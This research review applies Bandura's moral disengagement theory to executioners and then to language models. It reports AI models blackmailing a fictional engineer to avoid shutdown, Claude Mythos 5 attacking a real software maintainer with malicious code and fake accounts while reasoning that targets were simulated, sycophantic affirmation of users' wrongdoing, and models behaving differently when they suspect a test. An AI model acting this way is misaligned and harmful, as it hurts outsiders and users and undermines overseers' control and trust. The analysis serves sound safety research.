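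These accounts don't refute the study of the three states, because the two kinds of evidence probably miss different people. Staff in distress may leave the job before researchers survey them. Journalists look for people with a story to tell, so they hear less often from former executioners who are untroubled. Bandura also never claimed that excuses always work. He wrote that executions can leave people troubled and haunted, and that those who fail to suspend their self-sanctions bear the heaviest burden.

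### Before the job or after it

Osofsky and colleagues set out to test whether moral disengagement "enables" staff to carry out executions. For that to be true, the excuses must come first, and Bandura had written in 1999 that people do not ordinarily do harm until they have justified it to themselves. But the study compared groups at one time, so it cannot show whether executioners accepted the justifications before or after they joined the team.

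Some of them probably did so before. In an earlier project, Osofsky interviewed 50 people who worked on a prison's death row, and only two others declined. *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers*, in Psychiatric News, reported that most of the 50 worked there by choice. One executioner in the later study said they would stop if the work went against their morals and the Bible.

This fits Bandura's order but raises a different problem for his theory. Someone who has always supported the death penalty on religious grounds may have no guilt to remove, like the supporters of a just war in Dahl and Waltzer's objection. American courts similarly select jurors by excluding people who would never vote for death, so the remaining jurors may differ from other citizens before they hear the lawyers' arguments.

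Some researchers define moral disengagement as reasoning that comes before the harm. Neal and Cramer, in *Moral Disengagement in Legal Judgments*, describe it as a process through which people reason their way towards harming others. They applied it to forensic psychologists' willingness to assess whether a condemned prisoner is mentally competent to be executed. Asking about willingness is a sensible way to study people who have not yet done this work. But a psychologist who is willing because the task seems right could give the same answers about its benefits to society as one who had to talk themselves into it.

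Sudden events can be useful to study because they affect people who did not choose them. The lecture notes *Moral Disengagement* describe a 2006 study by McAlister, Bandura and Owen, who compared Americans' answers before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Moral disengagement and support for military force both rose. In the researchers' statistical model, the attacks increased support for force only by increasing disengagement.

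That is better evidence of change than a comparison between executioners and guards, since nobody chose to be exposed to the attacks. It is weaker evidence that excuses lead to harm. The attacks also gave Americans new evidence of a threat. The survey counted the belief that force can prevent more suffering than it causes as disengagement, and people who believe that will almost by definition support force in some circumstances. Supporting a war in a survey is also very different from fighting in one.

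When people repeat an act as part of their job, an excuse can come after some instances and before others. For example, an officer who takes part in ten executions might start to think of prisoners as less than human after the second, with eight still to come. Different excuses could also arise at different stages. People may need a worthy purpose before they agree to join an execution team, but they may not have a vivid worse act for comparison until they have done the job for some time and learned the details of the murders the prisoners committed.

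Fida and colleagues' account of organisations suggests that new staff could also learn excuses from older colleagues before doing anything wrong. This seems less likely on execution teams than in a company with a public relations department. One person La Nación interviewed said that execution staff never talk about that part of their work, even with their families or one another.

Researchers could question recruits to execution teams before their first execution and after each one, and keep questioning those who quit. If excuses make the work possible, recruits who accept more of them at the start should be more likely to stay. If doing the work leads people to adopt the excuses, the same officer should accept more of them after an execution than before it.

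## Language models asked to help excuse misconduct

Staff may pick up excuses from their colleagues, and anyone with a phone can now ask a language model for one. An office worker who has padded an expenses claim could ask for a message to the finance department explaining why the amount hardly matters. Bandura's theory applies here without any assumption about what happens inside the model, because the wrongdoer is a person who can feel guilty.

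Language models can write excuses. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), Ozer and Nti found that models asked to justify shortcuts used neutralization techniques without being prompted to. It is less clear how often models will write excuses for a user who has behaved badly, and how the excuses affect that user.

### A benchmark of 1,200 requests

Miller, Meservy and Hart (2026), in *Beyond Overt Harm*, introduced MoralRatBench, which tests whether models resist requests to justify questionable decisions at work. They combined 12 neutralization techniques with 20 workplace scenarios and 5 output formats to make 1,200 test cases, and ran them on eight leading models. Each case has two turns, so a model that refuses at first still has to answer a second message. Forty control scenarios contain ethical requests that a model should help with, so a model can't look ideal by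 refusing everything.

The eight models differed substantially in how well they resisted. Excuses in moral language were consistently harder to resist, and a model that refused the first message did not always refuse the second. In their abstract, Miller and colleagues do not name the models, list the techniques or explain how they scored the answers. They also do not report resistance rates, the size of the drop at the second message or the results for the control scenarios.

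The abstract gives no figures for denial of injury or for comparison. Denial of injury is one of Sykes and Matza's five techniques, so it is probably among the twelve. Comparison is not one of the five. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) mentions two later additions, the defence of necessity and the postponement of moral concern, but neither is a comparison with a worse act, so MoralRatBench may not test advantageous comparison at all.

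The benchmark is large enough to give a useful estimate of how often a model resists each technique. If Miller and colleagues crossed everything evenly, each technique appears in 100 cases per model. For a model that resisted half of them, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The real margin would be wider, because the 100 cases reuse the same 20 scenarios.

Excuses in moral language may be harder for models to resist because they sometimes describe a good reason. An employee who broke a confidentiality rule to protect a colleague from abuse might deserve help explaining why. The model has to judge whether that purpose was real and important enough, and Dahl and Waltzer raised the same problem about Bandura's questionnaires. A claim that nobody was hurt is easier to check if the scenario mentions the harm. If so, models should resist denial of injury better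 than appeals to loyalty, but only when they have evidence of the harm.

A second attempt matters because a user needs only one usable answer. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of first requests and, when the refused users ask again, refuses 80 percent of them. Users willing to ask twice would get the excuse 28 percent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), compared with 10 percent for those who ask only once. However, a model is right to change its answer if the second message contains facts that make the conduct acceptable.

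### Users who ask whether they were wrong

Many people who want reassurance describe a quarrel and ask what the model thinks, rather than asking for an excuse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how 11 models answered such people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Sycophancy means agreeing with users excessively or flattering them. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

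Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was wrong. In all the chosen posts, readers had voted that the writer was wrong. The models affirmed the writer's actions in 51 percent of these cases. The researchers also used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models affirmed these acts in 47 percent of cases on average.

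The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero only because the researchers selected posts where the verdict went against the writer. A different group of people would probably have sided with some of the writers. However, Cheng and colleagues checked their results against judgements from online workers and reached similar conclusions.

The 47 percent excludes replies that neither clearly affirmed the act nor clearly declined to. Only 1,432 of the median model's replies were clear either way. If that model answered all 6,560 statements, about 22 percent of its replies were clear and roughly 10 percent explicitly affirmed the act (0.47 × 0.22). That is much less alarming than 47 percent, although Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval.

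Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tried to separate sycophancy from honest disagreement about right and wrong. They took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's side. Eleven models then had to judge the narrator of each version either at fault or not at fault. On average, they cleared both narrators in 48 percent of conflicts.

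| Model | Conflicts in which it cleared both narrators |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% |

A model could get a high score just by being lenient. If it cleared each narrator at random 69 percent of the time, it would clear both in about 48 percent of conflicts (0.69²). A high score still means that the model's approval is weak evidence that the user did nothing wrong, since the other person might have received it too.

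In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a January 2026 student project, Wang found that 52 percent of the rewritten stories had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful versions reduced the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points. Wang still concluded that some of the sycophancy was real, because changing the instructions to the model affected it, especially when the model was already uncertain.

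But people who describe their own bad conduct leave out details too. If a user doesn't mention that a friend left the room in tears, the model can't know about that harm and may reasonably reply that the user did nothing wrong. The reply would be a distortion of consequences only if the user had mentioned the tears and the model dismissed them. A more careful reply would ask how the friend reacted. Cheng and colleagues recommend research on such follow-up questions, but warn that a model that always asked them would be tiresome.

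Training may encourage models to express approval. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, reinforcing the answer people prefer. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues examined such pairs for 1,445 requests for advice and found that 38 percent of the preferred answers emotionally validated the user, compared with 33 percent of the others. The difference is small, but a model trained on many such pairs could learn to validate users by default.

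### Effects on making amends

In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, Cheng and colleagues tested whether approval from a model affects what people do next. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from Reddit, as the person readers had judged to be in the wrong. They read a single reply without knowing about that verdict. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. In all three, the replies either affirmed what the person had done or disapproved of it. The table shows the difference that affirmation made on scales from 1 to 7.

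| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation. Neither a warmer style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these judgements and intentions.

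The experiments had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from affirmation. The affirming replies may have made people less willing to apologise, or the critical ones may have persuaded people who would otherwise have done nothing. Either way, choosing a flattering model over a critical one would affect users, but the effect of choosing a flattering model over no advice could be much smaller.

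The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This resembles the simplest form of distortion, in which people avoid thinking about the harm. But Cheng and colleagues did not sort the replies by type of excuse, so nobody knows how many played down harm, pointed to something worse or simply told users their feelings were understandable.

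The type of excuse might not matter much. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot could influence people's moral judgements without giving a reason. Approval from an apparently impartial adviser may have some of the effect that Bandura attributed to excuses. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described the affirming models as objective or fair, and those who saw the model as more objective were more strongly affected.

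The experiments also didn't measure guilt. A person might refuse to apologise because the reply had removed their guilt, or because it had convinced them they had done nothing wrong. Bandura's theory is about people who break their own standards, so it fits the first case better.

Users rated the affirming replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were about 13 percent more willing to consult the same source again. Developers who measure success by user satisfaction therefore have little reason to train models to stop affirming users.

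### The same conduct in different words

Other research suggests that models are much less indulgent. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and added short phrases to see whether the verdicts changed. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" in the narrator's voice slightly raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone, by 1.9 percentage points.

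The instructions given to the models help explain why the studies seem to disagree. In a smaller sample, chosen to include all kinds of verdict, 38.2 percent of answers blamed the narrator alone when the instructions asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. When the models received only the story, the share fell to 9.2 percent. Many of these replies offered sympathy and practical advice, and 21 percent of those to the unaltered stories gave no verdict. A model may therefore condemn an act when asked to judge it, but comfort the person responsible if they only describe what they did.

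None of the added phrases denied harm or mentioned a worse act. The nearest was a remark that the other person had "done this kind of thing before", which is more like blaming the victim. This remark was the most effective of the three additions meant to help the narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that it is also evidence, since a history of bad behaviour can be relevant to who is at fault.

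In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) asked models which people a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. They then altered the layout of the question without adding any evidence and counted how many answers changed.

| Model | Labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" | Order of the two cases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B-chat | 53% | 52% |
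| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38% | 78% |
| LLaMa3-8B-Instruct | 36% | 43% |
| LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct | 20% | 19% |

LLaMa2's answers changed about half the time, as they would if it had tossed a coin for each one. The 78 percent for Mistral suggests that it usually chose the same label, regardless of who would die. The largest of the four models was the most consistent, but a fifth of its answers still changed.

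A model's habit of choosing one label can look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg found that an earlier study had placed certain outcomes under one label more often than under the other. When they reproduced its method, "Case 1" was the choice that favoured the larger group in 6,256 of 8,342 relevant dilemmas, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to favour saving more people 75 percent of the time.

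These models are now old, and choosing whom a car should hit is very different from excusing an expenses claim. But the newer models that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested also changed about 23 percent of their verdicts on the unaltered stories when they had to explain before judging, while repeating the same question produced some disagreement in 4 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the model. A test that uses a single phrasing to measure resistance to denial of injury may instead measure how models respond to that phrasing. The five output formats in MoralRatBench provide some protection against this if Miller and colleagues also varied the wording of each excuse.

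### Explaining an excuse or endorsing it

A model's judgment of an act also doesn't reliably predict whether it will help with it. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that GPT-5 consistently condemned morally questionable acts but often helped when users asked directly. It always refused in a comparison scenario where the user stated a malicious purpose. Köbis and colleagues found something similar using a kind of die-rolling task economists use to measure lying. Scientific American reported that models with their default safeguards readily followed requests to cheat, and that general reminders about honesty had little or only moderate effect.

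Newer models differ in how readily they comply. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals: how frontier AI models diverge on ethical dilemmas* describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday scenarios by Benedict Brady. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24 percent of requests that would break a moral duty. It was also one of the three models that scored the answers by majority vote, so the scoring could favour its own standards. The requests were mostly to do something, such as hand over confidential data, so the results don't show how the model would respond to someone who had already done something wrong and wanted an excuse.

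It is sometimes appropriate for a model to help with an excuse. A novelist may need a thief who thinks "they'll never miss it", and a teacher may want the same sentence for a lesson on rationalisation. A defence lawyer may tell a court that the loss was small, if that is true, to argue for a lighter sentence. A model can explain how someone might think or how an argument works without endorsing the excuse, that is, without presenting it to the user as a good reason for what they did.

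A scorer who sees only a model's reply cannot tell whether the model is voicing a character's excuses or excusing a real user's misconduct. *PRISON* (2025), for example, scored moral disengagement in models playing criminal suspects. A statement counted if the suspect was mainly responsible for the crime, blamed someone else more, and intended to escape moral responsibility. But a model that plays a guilty suspect convincingly will make such statements, so the score may measure acting ability as much as any willingness to excuse a real user's crime. The definition also requires the suspect to blame someone else, so it would miss one who admitted sole responsibility but claimed that nobody was hurt.

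Showing the scorer the user's request helps, but people can lie about their purpose. If someone claims to be writing a novel but asks for a message to their own employer that includes the date of the missing payment, they probably want to send it. A scorer can take such details into account, but honest novelists may also ask for realistic details.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked two people to sort free-form replies into five kinds of verdict, and the two agreed on 66 percent of them. Agreement rose to 89 percent when the only question was whether the reply blamed the narrator at all. A benchmark for excuses, which are more complicated to judge, would likewise be more reliable if it used narrow questions.

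To test for distortion of consequences, the scenario could state the harm, and the scorer could check whether the reply describes it as smaller. For advantageous comparison, a reply could correctly rank one act as worse than another, but it would fail if it concluded that the lesser act was acceptable. Neither rule would penalise a lawyer's truthful plea for a lighter sentence. Fiction would need separate treatment, because a thief's excuses in a novel would break both rules.

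Replies that do both are harder to score. A model might warn the office worker that the padded claim is dishonest and then write the message saying the amount hardly matters. The warning may keep the worker from believing the excuse, but the finance department receives only the message.

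## Which human findings hold for language models

A model that writes an excuse for an office worker is helping with someone else's misconduct. Companies also have models read email, run programs and change files on their own, and a model can do harm during this work. Researchers can then compare what the model does with what it writes about the harm. The table gives the result for five findings about people.

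| Finding in people | Result in language models |
|---|---|
| People learn excuses from others | Partly supported: training text changes conduct, but the experiments did not single out either excuse |
| Excuses work by lowering expected guilt | Untested |
| Evident harm restrains people | Contradicted for one model in one situation, unclear for newer models |
| Some excuses matter more than others | Supported for how often they appear, untested for their effect |
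| Questionnaires measure a lasting trait | Untested for moral disengagement, doubtful for other moral scales |

### Learning excuses from text

Language models pick up excuses from their training text, rather than from friends, colleagues and leaders as people do. The excuses in that text are presumably why Ozer and Nti's models produced neutralization techniques unprompted. It is less obvious that they also affect what a model does.

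In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the safety training had left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of conversations. When the model had emails to read and tools to use, it reverted to the expectations about AIs it had learned in its original training, probably in large part from science fiction in which AIs behave badly.

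Two results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, although the stories were not about blackmail or anything like it.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. A token is a word or a fragment of one.

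| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations much like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

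Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour made only a modest difference until the answers also explained why the behaviour was good. The result of training on advice is more surprising, because the user had to decide what to do and the model only discussed it, yet the training changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself.

Misconduct depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Another model had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 percent. Rewriting may have changed what the answers recommended as well as the reasons they gave, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reasons alone caused the difference.

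Kutasov and colleagues also published samples of what the models wrote in the blackmail test. Before the extra training, one model wrote that its primary goal was to serve American interests and that a shutdown would prevent it from doing so. After training on the advice, a model in the same position wrote that having this goal "doesn't justify any means to achieve it". The first model gave a moral justification, but it did not claim that blackmail would do the engineer little harm or that someone else had done worse.

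Training of this kind, known as alignment training, is meant to make models behave as their developers intend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that it often generalises poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This criticism comes from inside the same company, where Lindsey leads a different kind of research.

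The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues had the same problem with their most direct method. Training on near-copies of the tests lowered misconduct on those tests but not in separate audits. The training on advice did better in the audits. But most of these experiments used older and smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues warned that the methods might work less well as models become more capable.

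The evidence on the two excuses is therefore indirect. Text changes a model's conduct, and text that gives reasons changes it more, but none of these experiments compared a model trained on stories in which characters say "no harm done" with a copy trained on the same stories without that line. If the first model then did more harm, that would show it had learned to use the excuse as well as write it.

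### What could play the part of guilt

In Bandura's explanation, excuses work by reducing expected guilt. A version of this explanation could apply to a language model that feels nothing, but the model would need an internal state that grows stronger when it considers a harmful act, makes the act less likely, and weakens when an excuse is present. If an excuse increased misconduct without weakening any such state, its effect would need a different explanation.

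Researchers can already look for moral concerns inside a language model. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of five of them in 14 models: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. As a model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for descriptions of cruelty, for example, and subtracted the average activations for descriptions of other wrongs. The result is a direction in the activations that goes with concern about care.

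They checked these directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and found that the models separated the concerns in much the way people did. When they added a direction to a model's activations as it ran, its moral answers shifted predictably, so the directions affect what a model writes. They found similar patterns even in models trained only on ordinary text, before any training to behave well.

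A direction for care does not measure guilt, because it may record only that a text is about cruelty, whoever committed it. Self-sanctions such as guilt concern a person's own conduct and standards. A cashier can recognise theft in a newspaper story without feeling at all restrained by it.

The same tools could still test Bandura's account. Researchers would first look for a direction that separates "I am about to do this harm" from "someone else is about to do it", and check that strengthening it makes the model refuse more often. They would then add the excuse "they'll never miss it" to the task. If Bandura is right, the excuse should weaken the signal along that direction and increase misconduct. If the researchers then restored the signal, the excuse should lose most of its effect.

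The excuse might work on a language model without any of this, since text in which somebody says "they'll never miss it" often continues with a theft. Even in people, guilt may explain only a small part of the effect, as it did in the doping experiment.

Researchers also cannot count on finding the answer in visible reasoning, the text in which a model works through a task before responding. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If the visible reasoning contains no excuse, the model may not have needed one, or it may have done the relevant processing without writing it down.

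### Telling a model that its target is real

The best evidence on whether signs of harm restrain a model comes from an accident. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do. According to its *Incident Report*, it runs these tests with open internet access and some safety filters off. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

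Mythos 5 instead targeted a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise, submitting malicious code to the maintainer's project and creating fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

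During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether better evidence that the targets were real people would have stopped the attack. In a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.

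The researchers then added as many as 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs, the model continued the task with simulated responses, so nothing reached the internet. In others, the researchers asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run ended with malicious code.

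Adding a section that told the model not to attack had a much larger effect than the evidence of harm, but 3 of 25 runs still continued. This suggests that Mythos 5 responded more to the limits of its task than to the interests of the person outside it, although the order may also have worked because it was blunter than the clarifications.

Other models showed a gap between answers and conduct too. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight at most in the rest.

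These results only partly contradict the human finding. The clarifications were words in a summary, so they were more like the cries Milgram's participants heard through a wall, which hardly lowered obedience, than like a victim in the same room. A model that works through text has no obvious equivalent of being in the same room as the victim. The replay does show that a model can correctly describe a harm and cause it anyway, so testing a model only with questions about harm will miss the problem.

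### Whether the model was making an excuse

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was not. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. The most common, in 90 percent of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which is normal for a human programmer who uses Claude. In 17 percent of answers, the model argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. The model was assuming that the attack was authorised, which was the point in question.

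Denying that a victim exists is an extreme way of disputing the harm, so these arguments resemble distortion of consequences. All of the invalid arguments supported going ahead with the attack. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues called this a form of motivated reasoning, but thought the likely motive was to complete the task. In Bandura's theory, the motive is to avoid self-reproach, though either motive could produce the same sentences.

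Whether the excuse or the conduct came first is as hard to establish here as it was for executioners and school bullies. In Mythos 5, the two seem to have grown together. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned the model after every turn. As the task went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

Many other runs contained no excuse. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained any visible reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The rest might be cases of ignoring the consequences, the simplest form of distortion, or the harm might never have been part of the model's processing.

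Anthropic got a different result when it replicated a separate incident with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, the order Bandura's theory requires. But the surroundings were in fact simulated, so a model that said so may have been making a sound inference, just as a participant in Milgram's laboratory who suspected a trick would have been right.

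### Newer models in a hundred situations

The replays all start from a single episode, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them several times each. The table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. For runs in which it did not, the last column shows the main reason found in the model's visible reasoning.

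| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
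| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models that Anthropic released after Mythos 5 did far better. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0 percent in GPT-5.5 to 7 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent in GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it met or expected practical difficulties. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have got past them. Opus 4.8 might also have had a higher rate with more space, since it ran out in 153 of its 200 runs.

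It isn't certain that harm restrains the newer Claude models more. They raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. A model that behaves well because it detects a test might behave differently elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate this explanation from a real improvement.

In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the responses it was receiving were fabricated. Its 32 percent attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack a real person, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

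### Which excuse models use most

In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) found that moral justification was the dominant mechanism in models' visible reasoning and that disregard of consequences was secondary. This fits the sample from the blackmail test and the results of MoralRatBench, in which excuses in moral language were harder for models to resist. Bandura and colleagues found roughly the same order among Italian schoolchildren in 1996.

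The situation can easily reverse the order. Mythos 5's invalid arguments were all about whether the maintainer was real, because it is natural to assume that the targets in a hacking exercise are pretend. A task that serves a national interest supplies a worthy purpose instead. The Swedish pupils likewise blamed the victim when the story portrayed the victim as mean.

How often an excuse appears is also a poor measure of its effect. An excuse can appear in most harmful runs without affecting them. In the Swedish surveys, even whether an excuse was associated with more or less bullying could depend on which other variables were in the statistical model. To rank the excuses by their effect, researchers would have to add or remove each one while keeping the rest of the task the same.

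### Scales written for people

A language model can answer Bandura's 32 statements, but its total score may not mean anything. A propensity scale is useful for people because they differ in lasting ways that also show up in what they do. The equivalent for models would be lasting differences between them that predict how they behave in actual tasks.

Evidence from other moral scales is discouraging. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Abdurahman and colleagues, which found too little variation in models' answers and only weak correlations between measures that should be related. They also cite Nunes and colleagues, who found inconsistencies between the general principles models endorsed and their judgements of particular cases.

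Kasat, Singh and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, scored more than 600 answers from 13 models on Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Adults mostly reason at stage 4, which centers on upholding law and social order. The models' answers overwhelmingly fell in stages 5 and 6, which appeal to rights and universal principles, regardless of model size. Kasat and colleagues think training has taught the models the vocabulary of mature reasoning, and the scores alone don't show that the models are morally more mature than most adults.

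A given model also scored almost the same on each of six dilemmas, with a consistency above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such consistency might indicate a stable trait in a person, but a model may just be answering every moral question in the same style.

Statistics designed for groups of people can mislead when the "group" is one model answering repeatedly. Suppose a model answers the 32 statements 100 times and nearly always gives the same answers. The little variation that remains is random, so the correlations between statements are close to zero, and so is Cronbach's alpha. The scale then looks unreliable even though the model's answers are consistent. If the researchers pool ten models and some tend to agree with any statement, alpha may be high even if the scale doesn't measure excuses. In addition, 1,000 questionnaires from ten models are still evidence about only ten models.

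Models may also have been trained on the questionnaire, which has been in print since 1996, and on many papers explaining that agreeing with its statements is a bad sign. Their answers can change with the layout of a question, as Oh and Demberg found with questions about driverless cars. A scale of moral disengagement might still work for models, but a researcher would first have to show that its scores stay much the same when the wording changes, and that models with higher scores do more harm in actual tasks.

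Another problem is that *PRISON* borrows the term "moral disengagement" but applies it only to statements in which the speaker shifts blame. Its score therefore mainly reflects displacement of responsibility and attribution of blame, and leaves out playing down harm and pointing to worse acts.

*PRISON*'s main figure is even broader. It covers five criminal traits, including false statements and fake emotions as well as moral disengagement, so it is not a rate of moral disengagement alone. In all eight models, more than half of the sentences contained at least one of the five. The models were playing characters in 60 scenes adapted from crime films, sometimes with instructions to commit a crime. Those instructions raised the share by only about 5 percent in most models, perhaps because the scenes already made clear what kind of character the model was playing.

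### Reasons before and after a choice

Researchers who study excuses in people worry that an explanation may come after the act and have nothing to do with its cause. The same worry applies to models, but in one respect it is easier to investigate, because a researcher can tell the model whether to write the explanation before or after the act.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave language models 640 dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save. The models reasoned before choosing in one version and explained their choice afterward in the other. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, some about outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and others about duties, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

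The model's reasons leaned towards duties when it wrote them before choosing and towards outcomes when it wrote them afterwards. The dilemmas were the same, so the reasons depended partly on when the model gave them. An explanation written afterwards is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its choice. Reasoning written beforehand could have influenced the choice, but the order alone doesn't show that it did.

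Distortion of consequences is a claim about outcomes. If models talk more about outcomes when they explain themselves afterwards, a study of explanations given after the act may find more distortion than a study of the reasoning before it. Samway and colleagues did not code excuses, so this remains a prediction.

Kasat and colleagues found that some of the 13 models they tested systematically gave a moral justification for one course of action and chose another. The mismatch persisted across model sizes and ways of asking. Along with Mythos 5's accurate answers about the harm it was doing, this is a good reason to measure models' behavior directly and to treat what they say about it as a separate result.

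### A test that would decide more

People and models have so far done different tasks. The athletes imagined doping, the pupils imagined teasing, and Mythos 5 worked on a hacking exercise. A better comparison would give people and models the same everyday situations, such as a padded expenses claim, a scraped car or an error in a customer's bill. Both should carry out the task on a computer, because what they say they would do can differ from what they do.

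Each situation would have three versions that state the same harm and differ only in a colleague's remark, as in the cashier experiment suggested earlier. The colleague would say something irrelevant in one version, play down the harm in another, and mention a worse act in the third.

After the task, participants would estimate how much harm they had done. If a remark playing down the harm increases misconduct but doesn't change that estimate, it may have encouraged participants rather than distorted their view of the harm. Researchers could then show everyone further evidence of the harm and have them choose again, to see whether the evidence weakens the effect of one excuse more than the other.

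The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose 50 percent of participants misbehave without an excuse and 60 percent with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number needed in each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384.

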